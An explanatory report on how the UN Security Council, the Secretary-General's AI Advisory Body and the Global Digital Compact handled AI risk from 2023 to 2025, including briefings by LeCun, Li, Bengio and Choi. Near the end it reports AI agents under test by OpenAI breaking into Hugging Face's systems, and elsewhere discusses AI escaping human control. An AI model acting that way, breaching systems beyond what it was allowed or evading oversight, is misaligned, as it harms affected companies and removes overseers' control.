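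False information came up much more often, with every member except Brazil and Ecuador raising it. Governments had already dealt with it. France, for instance, cited disinformation campaigns in Mali, the Central African Republic and the war in Ukraine. Members also raised catastrophic risk from misuse. Britain spoke of AI helping states or terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction, and Albania of advanced biological weapons. Brazil was alarmed by news that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours. Many members talked about autonomous weapons, which Malta wanted to ban outright and Ecuador wanted to ban wherever human control was insufficient.

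Poorer countries' access to AI was another large theme. The United Arab Emirates feared that heavy regulation would hold back emerging economies. China accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology. Gabon wanted local people to learn to use the AI tools that peacekeepers bring, so that the benefits would last after the peacekeepers left.

Jerome Glenn, a futurist at the think tank the Millennium Project, complained in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (Glenn, 2023) that no speaker had distinguished the narrow AI of the day from general AI or explained why general AI would need different rules. The missing distinction helps to explain how a diplomat could go from deepfakes to runaway machines in a few sentences and propose much the same ethical framework for both.

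### Doubts about the Council

Three members questioned whether the Security Council should lead on AI. Russia's representative, Polyanskiy, was the bluntest. He said the choice of venue was "not obvious" and that the British note gave no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security. He wanted experts to define the risks first, which he thought would probably take years, and noted that other UN groups were already discussing weapons and cybersecurity. He had also asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and said it agreed with Russia, although the reply he read out listed three ways AI could threaten peace.

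Brazil's objection was more careful. Its ambassador opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then argued that AI is mostly a civilian technology and that it was too early to treat it mainly as a security matter. He preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Ghana likewise said that all UN members had an equal stake in the rules. Neither country claimed AI was safe, and a government could fully accept Zeng's warning and still want the Assembly to deal with the risk.

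Other members saw a role for the Council. Malta thought it should anticipate threats, and Switzerland wanted it to monitor AI while following the Assembly's lead on law. Russia did not try to keep out Clark and Zeng, whom the Council admitted without a vote. Eight days later, the Council rejected another proposed briefer, with three votes in favour and 12 abstentions.

### No text, and a board already planned

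The meeting produced no resolution, presidential statement (a text that all members agree to) or other negotiated text that could have included Zeng's warning. The United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023) lists everything the Council issued that month: three resolutions, on Yemen, Haiti and the Central African Republic, and five press statements, none of them about AI. The Council issued no presidential statements on any subject. Security Council Report's *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) sums up the AI meeting as "contrasting perspectives".

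Because Guterres announced his advisory board in the chamber, the meeting can look like its origin. The earlier documents rule this out:

- In 2020 he published a "Roadmap for Digital Cooperation". According to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, he already intended to set up a board on AI that would include governments, companies, academics and civil society.
- A United Nations policy brief of May 2023 proposed a "high-level advisory body for AI". It also asked states to consider a fund for research on the "existential risks" of ungoverned AI, an idea that came from another of his advisory boards.
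- On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that he would create the body after a summit on development that September.
- On 6 July he mentioned the plan again, at a UN conference on AI in Geneva, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted the day before the Council met.

At most, the meeting added some urgency or publicity. It does not seem to have changed the timetable, because Guterres launched the body in October, after the September summit, much as he had said in June he would.

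The warnings that researchers and company heads made in public that spring are more likely to have influenced Guterres. The plan for a board was three years old and still unfulfilled when he revived it, and in June he quoted those warnings at the same briefing where he promised the board. He also said that his senior managers had recently met the head of OpenAI and several other experts. If AI developers influenced him, they probably did so before the Council met. Even this is uncertain, because generative AI had alarmed governments for many other reasons and he had already wanted such a board in 2020.

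Extinction was a less prominent concern by the time the Advisory Body began work, with Zeng among its members. In the United Nations (2023) press release on its launch, Guterres said that, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", malicious use of AI could undermine trust in institutions, social cohesion and democracy.

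## The Secretary-General's Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact, 2023–2024

Zeng Yi could only speak at the Security Council, but as a member of the Advisory Body he could help write its reports. The Body published two. In the first report's chapter on risks, published in December 2023, members wrote that some people feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. They dropped that sentence from the second report, published in September 2024, and mentioned extinction only as a fear of people they had consulted. Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they promised to set up a scientific panel on AI, as the Body had proposed in its first recommendation. There is little evidence that worried members gave up the sentence in exchange for the panel.

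### Who sat on the Body

According to the UN, the Body had 39 members from 33 countries and a term of 12 months from 26 October 2023. The public call for candidates, the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed both self-nominations and nominations by governments. A set of slides, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. António Guterres chose the members, without a vote by governments. Members served in a personal capacity, so even the ministers and officials among them spoke only for themselves.

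The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) also lists Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft. Employees of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, were therefore helping to write advice on how to govern it.

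At least two members had publicly expressed concern about human extinction. Zeng had warned the Security Council about it three months earlier, and Jaan Tallinn of Estonia had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Others may have shared the concern, but most of the posts on the list suggest different priorities. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, later co-wrote the 2026 criticism of talk about "loss of control". Abeba Birhane advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability, and Nighat Dad ran a digital rights group in Pakistan.

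Amandeep Gill was also a member. As a diplomat at the Geneva weapons talks, he had told reporters that the robots were not taking over the world. By 2023 he was Guterres's envoy on technology, and his office housed the Body's small staff.

### The interim report

The members met an end-of-year deadline. According to the UN (2023), they launched an interim report on 21 December 2023 that proposed seven functions for international AI governance. Kaye (2024) notes in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that the Body had been formed only two months earlier.

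In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the UN AI Advisory Body sorted risks by source. Some come from technical limits, such as bias and invented facts, and some from misuse, such as deepfakes. Others arise when people work with machines and trust them too much or lose their jobs to them. The Body added a group of "larger safety issues", mostly about autonomous weapons and police surveillance. At the end of the paragraph on these issues, it wrote that there was "also concern" about uncontrollable AI, including the possibility that it "could pose an existential threat to humanity", and noted in brackets a debate over whether and how to assess such threats.

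The Advisory Body's members attributed this concern to others without saying who held it. But ten pages later they wrote in their own voice that they could not exclude a "rogue AI escaping control" and creating even greater dangers. That is a weak claim, since very little can be ruled out, but they gave it as one reason for building a global capacity to monitor AI, report incidents and respond to emergencies. They included "off-switches" in a table of future tasks, and estimated that states would need more than 36 months to put such emergency measures in place.

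They also borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental policy, arguing that scientific uncertainty about risks should not stop governments from acting. In its *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford University asked the Body to go further by making precaution one of its guiding principles and noting that it applied to an existential catastrophe from AI. The members instead kept the same five principles in the final report, as Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) points out, and put precaution in a footnote listing environmental law.

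### What changed in the final report

A word search misleadingly makes the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), look bolder than the interim report, because it ignores where the words appear. The final report contains both "extinction" and "superintelligence", while the interim report contains only one of the five terms, "existential".

The new chapter on risks omits the sentence about an existential threat. It covers bias, surveillance, disinformation, energy use and danger to peace and security. The word "extinction" appears near the end, where the members reflect on what kind of institution AI might need. They wrote that discussions about AI "often resolve into extremes". They had met people who expected boundless benefits from cheap and helpful systems, and people who feared division, unemployment "and even extinction". In the summary, a footnote at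 this point links to the statement on extinction risk that AI researchers and company heads signed in 2023. The members then said that they did not know what would happen and had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".

It is a fair description of a divided field, but pairing extinction with utopia makes a position between them seem sensible. A 5 per cent chance of boundless prosperity would require little of a government now, whereas a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be an emergency. The members might have answered that nobody can put a number on either, and in 2024 there was no agreed scientific way to do so.

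They were more direct about control, writing as their own view that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will develop. This is close to what Jack Clark told the Security Council in 2023, but much milder than a warning about loss of control, since a company can fail to control what a chatbot writes and still be able to turn it off.

The members had also further developed a second way of classifying risk, which they had first tried in the interim report. They called compiling a full list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and instead grouped risks by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. They wanted policy to focus less on what the risk is and more on who is exposed and who should be accountable. The chapter applies this approach to children, who in the members' view need protection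 from addictive products and from experiments, and a say in design.

This method helps find people whom officials overlook, but it is poorly suited to extinction, because a danger to everybody has no especially vulnerable group. The scheme lists autonomous weapons, terrorism and the escalation of conflict under international security, but it does not list extinction. It therefore has room for catastrophic risk from misuse, but no obvious place for an AI system that acts on its own.

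Between its two reports, the Body held 18 "deep dive" consultations with more than 500 experts. Several dealt with peace and security, and others with subjects such as agriculture, gender, copyright and religious faith, but none was about loss of control over AI.

### The survey of experts

The members also had poll results suggesting that experts ranked loss of control low. From 13 to 25 May 2024, Gill's office polled 348 AI experts in 68 countries, about half of them from the UN's Western group, which includes western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia. The office asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months, first overall and then in 14 areas. The experts answered on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

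Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. Damage to the integrity of information ranked highest of the 14 areas, at 78 per cent, followed by states' use of AI in armed conflict (75 per cent), inequality from control over AI (74 per cent), and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups (72 per cent).

Loss of control was an example under "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", as was deceptive behaviour by AI agents, but extinction was not among the 14 options. About 42 per cent of the experts were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions, which ranked 13th. Only unintended interactions among AI systems, such as trading programs causing a crash, worried fewer experts.

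The result is very weak evidence about views on extinction risk, because the question covered only 18 months. Someone who expected AI to kill everybody in the 2030s could truthfully have ticked "not concerned". The sample was also drawn from a network rather than a cross-section of the field. Gill's office invited people whom it and the Body already knew, including participants in the deep dives, then added others on recommendation, particularly from regions often left out of these discussions.

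In this survey, experts from outside the Western group were more worried about unintended autonomous action than those within it, with averages of 3.28 and 2.95. That gap was the second largest of the 14, just behind the one for inaccurate information in fields such as medicine. The finding deserves more attention than the members gave it, because diplomats and campaigners sometimes treat loss of control as a worry of rich countries, and poorer countries as concerned with access and fairness.

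One in six of the experts who were very concerned about unintended harms named AI agents among the trends likely to have the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

### How the members argued

The best public account of the members' disagreements comes from Davos in January 2024, where several of them met reporters with Guterres. When a Financial Times journalist asked what they had disagreed about, Manyika described an early debate over whether to focus on long-term risks or current issues. But the group soon "got very practical", he said, according to the UN transcript, and the debate did not last long.

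He also described differences between North and South and over institutions. Members from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. Some members wanted to name an institution immediately, while others preferred to decide its purpose first.

Marietje Schaake, a Dutch technology policy expert at Stanford University, said she was struck by how harmonious the group had been. She said members promoted the causes they cared about, such as women or young people, rather than opposing one another's. Ian Bremmer, the American political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, said his biggest fear was that AI "is going to transform human beings in a few years" as people come to live with personal chatbots, and none of the three used the word extinction.

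Manyika, a co-chair, was sitting next to the Secretary-General, who had appointed him, so he may have played down the disagreement. Still, his account suggests how extinction came to receive less attention. If the choice is between present and future problems, "practical" people will choose the present ones. Zeng had told the Security Council that extinction was also a near-term risk, because AI could exploit human weaknesses, but that argument is lost when extinction is treated only as a long-term problem.

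Tallinn and Zeng may also have been outvoted, or may never have asked for a vote. Both reports carry a notice that they represent "a majority consensus" and that members do not have to endorse every point.

### An agency, but not yet

Guterres had told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, and the Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations for an international agency. The members decided against recommending one for the time being. They wrote that their consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments also had little appetite for "an expensive new organization".

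They made seven smaller recommendations instead:

- an independent scientific panel, with an annual report on AI's "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties", shorter digests every quarter, and special reports when new risks emerge
- a policy dialogue among governments and others, twice a year
- an exchange where standards bodies would compare and fill in technical standards for AI
- a network of centres to train people and share computing power
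- a global fund for AI
- a framework for the data used to train AI systems
- a small AI office at UN headquarters to support the rest

The network, the fund and the data framework are mainly meant to share AI's benefits. The members estimated that closing the worst of the gap would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. They also found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them. For many governments, that exclusion was probably a more pressing problem than the risk of losing control of AI.

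The members returned to loss of control when they discussed a future agency. They listed developments that might justify creating one: the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they said were absent from the systems of the day. In a footnote, they suggested that the policy dialogue could debate a ban on developing uncontainable systems. As a precedent, they cited the 1975 limits on gene-splicing research, which essentially prohibited high-risk experiments that scientists could not be sure of containing.

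The members treated AI escaping control as a condition under which their advice would change, without asserting that it would happen. Mozambique had made its call for a treaty conditional in much the same way. Both proposals have the same weakness because nobody said what evidence would be enough.

The members also wrote that AI moves so fast that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear. They proposed a "watching brief", under which the scientific panel could commission research on whether the conditions for an agency were being met, and governments could report serious incidents to one another at the dialogue. This would help only if states acted quickly on a warning. The Body had estimated in 2023 that enforcement and emergency measures would take more than three years to establish, so the panel would have to foresee uncontrollable systems at least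 that far ahead.

### What governments agreed to

While the Body was consulting, the General Assembly passed its first resolutions devoted to AI. The United States proposed resolution 78/265 in March 2024, and China proposed another, 78/311, that summer. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Their titles suggest what rival powers could agree on. The American one is about "seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one is about cooperation to build countries' capacity in AI. Neither title names a risk, and the closest phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", describes the AI that states want. Neither resolution set up a regular UN dialogue on governing AI, as the Advisory Body noted when it recommended one.

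The Global Digital Compact went further by committing governments to create two institutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. These resembled the first two of the Body's seven recommendations. Heads of state and government adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, together with the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on reforming international cooperation.

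The final report came too late to explain this. The UN (2024) released it on 19 September, three days before the Compact was adopted, which was too little time to add a new institution to a consensus text of that size. If the Body influenced the Compact, it did so through the interim report and through talks with diplomats. Both are plausible. Members or their staff briefed governments in January, March and April 2024, and the Council on Economic Policies' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a comment on the interim report, describes the Body's recommendations as part of the background to the Compact negotiations.

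### Was there a trade?

Members who feared extinction may have accepted softer wording in return for a panel that could issue warnings later. The final report offers some support for this reading. Someone worried about loss of control would ask for the ongoing monitoring and special reports on new risks that it describes, if the alternative was a single sentence that governments could ignore.

The interim report contained both the sentence on extinction and a proposal for the panel, so the sequence does not fit a trade of one for the other. The report proposed an expert-led assessment similar to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and suggested findings every six months, more often than the annual report in the final version. The members' stated reasons for the panel did not depend on extinction either. They wanted it mainly because AI companies knew far more than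 governments, and because policymakers could not tell real progress from hype. No member has publicly described a bargain.

There is much stronger evidence for the other reading, that the panel would have been created anyway because states of many views wanted one. Guterres had compared a future AI body to the IPCC before he appointed any members. Britain had already led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, used the example of climate change to argue that governments needed a shared scientific picture of AI before they could act together. Robert Trager, who had disputed Stuart Russell's case for banning autonomous weapons, was a core contributor to that paper. A panel appealed both to people who feared extinction and to those who thought the fear was overblown,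 since each side could expect the science to support its view.

The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with Russia, China and European countries all in favour (Euronews, 2026). The vote shows support for a panel that states had already promised, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it without the Body. The United States, which had let the Compact through in 2024, voted against, so the promise might have been harder to get a year or two later. The Body's main contribution may have been having a detailed proposal ready while every government was still willing to accept it.

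In a video message for the launch of the final report, Guterres spoke of "immediate and long-term risks, including to human rights", and of power concentrated in a few countries and companies (UN, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). According to a UN transcript, he told reporters in July 2026 that the General Assembly had decided on the panel in its follow-up to the Pact for the Future.

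The Body's members can more safely claim credit for some of the panel's design. They had suggested 30 to 50 experts serving in a personal capacity, and the panel has 40. But states narrowed the panel's mandate in resolution 79/325 by excluding military AI, although the Body had urged them to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The panel's work must also be "non-prescriptive", so the panel may report that AI systems are becoming uncontrollable but probably cannot tell governments that it is time to create an agency.

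## Researchers who disagreed before the Security Council, 2024 and 2025

While governments were working out the mandate of the new scientific panel, the Security Council met twice more on AI and heard four more researchers. In December 2024 Yann LeCun told members that there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI. In September 2025 Yoshua Bengio told them that humans might one day irreversibly lose control of AI, putting all of humanity at risk. LeCun and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. The other two, Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi of Stanford University, talked mostly about who gets to build AI and who benefits from it. None of the four used the word "extinction", and the Council issued no text after either meeting.

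### LeCun's case for calm

The United States held the Council's presidency in December 2024, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the meeting on the 19th. According to Security Council Report, American diplomats had asked beforehand, among other things, how states could reduce AI's risks while avoiding "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook's owner, Meta, had a ready answer to that question. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models.

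LeCun told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks, according to the verbatim record of its *9821st meeting* (2024). He said that current systems had learned mainly from text, did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory, could not really reason or plan, and picked up new skills more slowly than animals do. If they cannot plan, they cannot plot against people. The comparison with textbooks is also stronger than it may sound, because a chatbot that can only pass on information would give a criminal little more than a library does.

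LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would one day match and surpass human intellect, but that they would be very different from current systems. They would understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He also said they would do what people told them, because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape ours. The best version of this argument is that some people break laws because they already have aims of their own, whereas engineers choose both a machine's task and its limits, and could in principle build one that has no way to act outside them.

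LeCun did not explain how to write such limits, or how anyone would check that a system cleverer than its designers was keeping to them. The official record includes the words "probably over the next decade or two" in his sentence about obedience, but he was more likely saying when the machines would arrive. If so, he did not qualify his prediction of obedience with "probably", and he was less cautious than he appears in the record.

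He spent more of his time on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He thought people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that many governments would not let a few companies control their citizens' "digital diet". Assistants would also have to reflect every culture and language, which would require many versions built on shared foundations. He pointed out that the software running the internet had ended up open, and said open platforms had historically been more secure than private ones. People had downloaded Llama 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from it.

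LeCun asked governments to pool cultural material and computing power to train a free model for the whole world, and to align their rules so they would not hinder open models. Meta would have gained from such rules, just as Anthropic stood to gain from some of what Jack Clark recommended to the Council in 2023. Meta's interest is a reason to check LeCun's argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

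### Li's case for public money

Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, shared LeCun's worry about a handful of companies but wanted governments to do more of the work themselves. Training advanced systems takes so much data and computing power that a few large corporations and countries do most of it. She asked for a "moonshot mentality", with public funding for basic research, education and computing that went beyond small reforms. Her example was an American pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing power and government data.

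She also proposed a multilateral research institute, a network of centres that would pool countries' resources and set global norms for responsible AI. Li wanted to base those norms on "democratic values", which would probably have made it hard to persuade China and Russia to support the institute.

Li's third theme was evidence. She named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as known risks, said that much about their scale remained unclear, and called for a global research agenda to fill the gaps. She took no position on loss of control. An evidence-first policy works well for harms that build up gradually, because officials can measure them and change course, but less well for an irreversible disaster, which may itself be the first conclusive evidence. Li did not ask governments to wait for more research, however, and a research agenda could include early signs of loss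 of control.

### How members answered in December 2024

No member responded directly to LeCun's claim. South Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, came closest to contradicting it. According to the UN Security Council record, he said that future threats to peace included people abusing AI and AI "being out of human control". Slovenia's representative called AI both an existential threat and the greatest opportunity. He attributed the phrase to António Guterres, who had not used it in his speech that day. Guterres did say that humanity's fate must never be left to "the black box of an algorithm", but he was talking mainly about weapons.

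Mozambique and Ecuador, the two members that had used the researchers' vocabulary in July 2023, did not use it again. Mozambique's foreign minister still wanted binding rules, but on the use of AI in armed conflict, and no longer raised the idea of a treaty if AI proved an existential threat. Neither country explained the change, which may only reflect a new speaker with a new brief.

Blinken spoke only about misuse and malfunction, such as hacking, surveillance by repressive governments, and faulty weapons that might start a war by accident. He said the Council's members should help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, replied that the United States writes rules for others and exempts itself, and complained that it had blacklisted a Russian facial recognition company a week earlier. He agreed that AI must not "dominate human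 beings", but did not agree that the Council was the right place to discuss it.

### Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

South Korea held the Council's presidency in September 2025. The country's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate on 24 September, when many world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. States outside the Council could also speak, and so many did that the debate took more than one session. According to the UN transcript of a later session, a Turkish minister said the debate was on its third day.

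The South Korean concept note, attached to Cha's *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), does not warn of loss of control or extinction. It invited members to name "the most urgent risks associated with the misuse" of AI, so a diplomat who answered only that question had no reason to discuss a system that acts on its own. Britain's 2023 note did mention that many experts feared for humanity.

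One of the two guests, Bengio, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. More than 100 independent experts work on the report, with a mandate from 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It is meant to give governments a shared account of what scientists know about the safety of advanced AI and where they agree or disagree. Britain provides its secretariat, according to the UK Government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025). The UN backs the report but does not publish it, and no state negotiates its findings.

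Speaking by video, Bengio began with the trend. If progress continued at its recent pace, he said, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years. Companies had begun to use AI in their own AI research, which might speed things up further. Meanwhile scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions and not harm people. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, has him naming three dangers from the report:

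- **Concentration of power.** Systems as capable as people could give a few companies, countries or individuals an economic, political or military advantage over everyone else.
- **Malicious use.** AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run persuasive disinformation campaigns. He said it was already helping with cyberattacks.
- **Misalignment and, at the extreme, loss of human control.** If systems grew more capable than people without scientific guarantees of safety, he believed AI could end up operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk".

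Bengio discussed loss of control last and at greatest length, though the UN's press summary puts it first. He introduced the point about humanity with "I believe", so it is safer to read it as his judgement than as a finding of a hundred experts. He also said that governments should plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small", and did not tell the Council that disaster was likely.

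His evidence from existing systems was weaker than his argument. He cited chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises, deepfakes, and the tendency of AI systems to invent facts. The chatbot cases show developers failing to control their products. But a deepfake usually comes from a tool working as its user wants, and a system can invent facts without having any aim of its own.

Bengio called for far more research on safe AI and mentioned his own non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build a system that checks whether other AI systems are following their instructions. He also wanted software and hardware for verifying international agreements. Rival countries will not trust one another's word, he argued, so they need a way to detect cheating, as in nuclear arms control. He asked that governments be able to see how AI is being developed rather than leave the big decisions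 to companies, and he backed a call for international "red lines" that more than 200 people had signed that week.

In these remarks, the researchers did not request a particular Council decision, whereas Zeng Yi had proposed a working group in 2023. Bengio told members that they had the power to shape AI's path but did not say which of their powers to use.

### Choi's case for smaller models

Choi (2025) wrote in *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* that companies had put most of their money and effort into scaling, which means training on more data with more computing power. Scaling had produced impressive results, but it had left the most advanced models to a few companies in a few countries. Choi thought this also hurt science, because most of the world's researchers could not experiment at the frontier and the field lost what they might have discovered.

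She proposed designing systems that do more with fewer resources. Children acquire common sense by watching the world, not by reading large amounts of text, and she asked whether machines could learn in a similar way. Such systems would need far less data, adapt as they went along and recognise what they did not know. If they also performed well, a university or a small country could afford to build its own.

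Choi also wanted AI to serve more communities. Leading models worked worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions. She argued that developers could not fix these problems afterwards, because they came from the training data, the goals set in training and the tests used to judge success. She asked governments to fund risky research that markets neglect, build shared data sets and computing resources, and pay for cross-border fellowships and training.

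One of Choi's open questions was how to measure "value alignment across societies". When Bengio spoke of alignment, he was asking whether a system would do what people intend. Choi was asking which people, a question that even a perfect solution to Bengio's problem would not answer.

### Where the four part

Despite their other disagreements, all four complained that too few companies and countries control advanced AI. LeCun feared their power over what people read and hear, Li and Choi worried about the exclusion of everyone else, and Bengio feared that one company or country might come to dominate the rest.

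LeCun and Bengio also make more similar forecasts than their reputations suggest. Both expect machines to surpass people, LeCun in perhaps ten to twenty years and Bengio in as little as five to ten. Their main disagreement is over whether anyone knows how to keep such machines obedient. LeCun spoke of guardrails as something engineers will supply. Bengio had founded an organisation to try to invent one because he thinks nobody has done so yet.

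Evidence about the systems of 2024 and 2025 settles less of this dispute than LeCun and Bengio implied. If future machines will be as different as LeCun said, the harmlessness of these systems is no reason for comfort, and the chatbot misbehaviour Bengio relied on is not much reason for alarm. Bengio's argument works better if developers keep building on the same methods, so that present failures carry over to later systems.

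Later events went against LeCun's description of current AI. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A break-in requires a series of steps in a workable order, so his statement that AI "cannot really reason or plan" no longer fits. The guardrails were not inviolable either, whether the cause was misaligned agents, as Bengio says, or careless corporate oversight, as the critics of the UN panel say. The incident does not show that AI could kill everybody, and LeCun could fairly reply that OpenAI had not built the kind of machine he had in mind. But he told the Council in 2024 that there was no evidence that AI posed a much greater threat than textbooks, and a government that relied on that would have had to revise its view within two years.

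The disagreement about openness is partly implied, because Bengio did not mention open models in his briefing, but his second danger is an argument against them. LeCun's comparison with internet software works for flaws, since many people can find and fix a fault in a program that everyone can read, but not for a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen. That model is functioning properly, its users can strip out the safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. Yet keeping models closed makes Bengio's first danger worse by leaving power with a few firms. Choi's proposal has the same problem, because a small, cheap and highly capable model would help a terrorist group as well as a university in Nairobi.

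The risk of releasing models openly therefore depends on how capable they are. In 2024 it was reasonable to think that open models added little to what criminals could already find. That view becomes harder to defend as models improve, and by 2025 Bengio was telling the Council that AI was helping attackers. Both sides can cite the 2026 break-in. The agents came from a company that keeps its strongest models closed, so secrecy did not prevent it. But people knew whose agents they were, and copies running on strangers' computers would be much harder to trace and stop.

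The four also disagreed about which harms most deserve governments' limited attention. LeCun thought that predictions of a flood of AI disinformation had "clearly been overblown", although disinformation was one of Li's three examples and came up in nearly every member's speech in 2023. Choi was concerned with people whom AI serves badly now. Bengio argues that if the whole of humanity is at stake, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a large effort to prevent it. Critics usually object that this could be said of any imagined catastrophe, so there must be some reason to think the chance is more than negligible. The incident of 2026 is a limited reason to think so, because it makes an early step in the argument more believable but leaves the later steps as uncertain as before.

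Some of this competition is artificial. Li's research institute could study how to control AI, and Choi's systems that recognise what they do not know would presumably be safer as well as cheaper. Defences against an AI agent that breaks into a network should also help against a criminal who uses such an agent. But South Korea asked delegations to keep their speeches to three minutes, and most spent that time on problems they already had.

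### The replies in September 2025

President Lee repeated a comparison made by Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, who likens today's AI to a cute tiger cub. Lee said the cub might grow up to devour us or become a beloved companion like the tiger in the film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He acknowledged that many experts warn of humanity's downfall, and said that if it came, the reason would probably be a failure to agree on common rules. He also used Bengio's phrase about AI escaping human control. But the results he described, according to the United Nations transcript, were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which are more familiar dangers that come from people using AI.

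Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon". He praised the International AI Safety Report and its chairman, but the dangers he listed himself were weapons, disinformation, miscalculation and escalation. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, replied most directly to Bengio. She agreed that people could not supervise AI systems without transparency, and added that the main obstacle was that countries did not trust one another. She repeated Guterres's view that AI was both an existential threat and a great opportunity, though she had begun by saying that it was neither artificial nor intelligent.

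The American representative rejected the idea of extinction risk. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. He said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over the governance of AI. His reasoning, which had something in common with LeCun's, was that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

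Nine months earlier, Blinken had wanted the Council to help enforce norms. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted the change of tone. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in between, and there is no sign that either LeCun or Bengio influenced the change.

Russia's representative said that AI could add as much as $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 but could also take over nearly 40 per cent of jobs. He said rich countries were better placed to benefit and warned that the widening gap might lead to social tension and new conflicts. According to the Stimson Center, Russia still held that work in the Council would duplicate work elsewhere. China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for consensus on global governance and for AI development that includes everyone.

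Pakistan's defence minister said that in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He argued that AI makes it easier to resort to force and leaves less time for diplomacy. This could lead to catastrophe without a disobedient machine or a terrorist, a possibility that none of the four researchers had discussed at length.

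African members sounded much closer to Choi than to Bengio. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for other countries' technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister called the subject "quite visceral" because earlier inventions such as gunpowder had brought Africans so much suffering.

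The UN's press officers opened their summary of the debate with speakers' view that the "misuse or weaponization" of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. The danger Bengio described at greatest length was that AI might stop obeying anyone, which the summary's first paragraph did not mention.

### No text from either meeting

The Council had nothing to adopt at the December 2024 meeting where LeCun and Li spoke. As of September 2025, Security Council Report's list of AI documents included only one formal statement by the Council, and it was about science and technology in general. Switzerland drafted that statement, and the Council adopted it in October 2024. In it, members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically.

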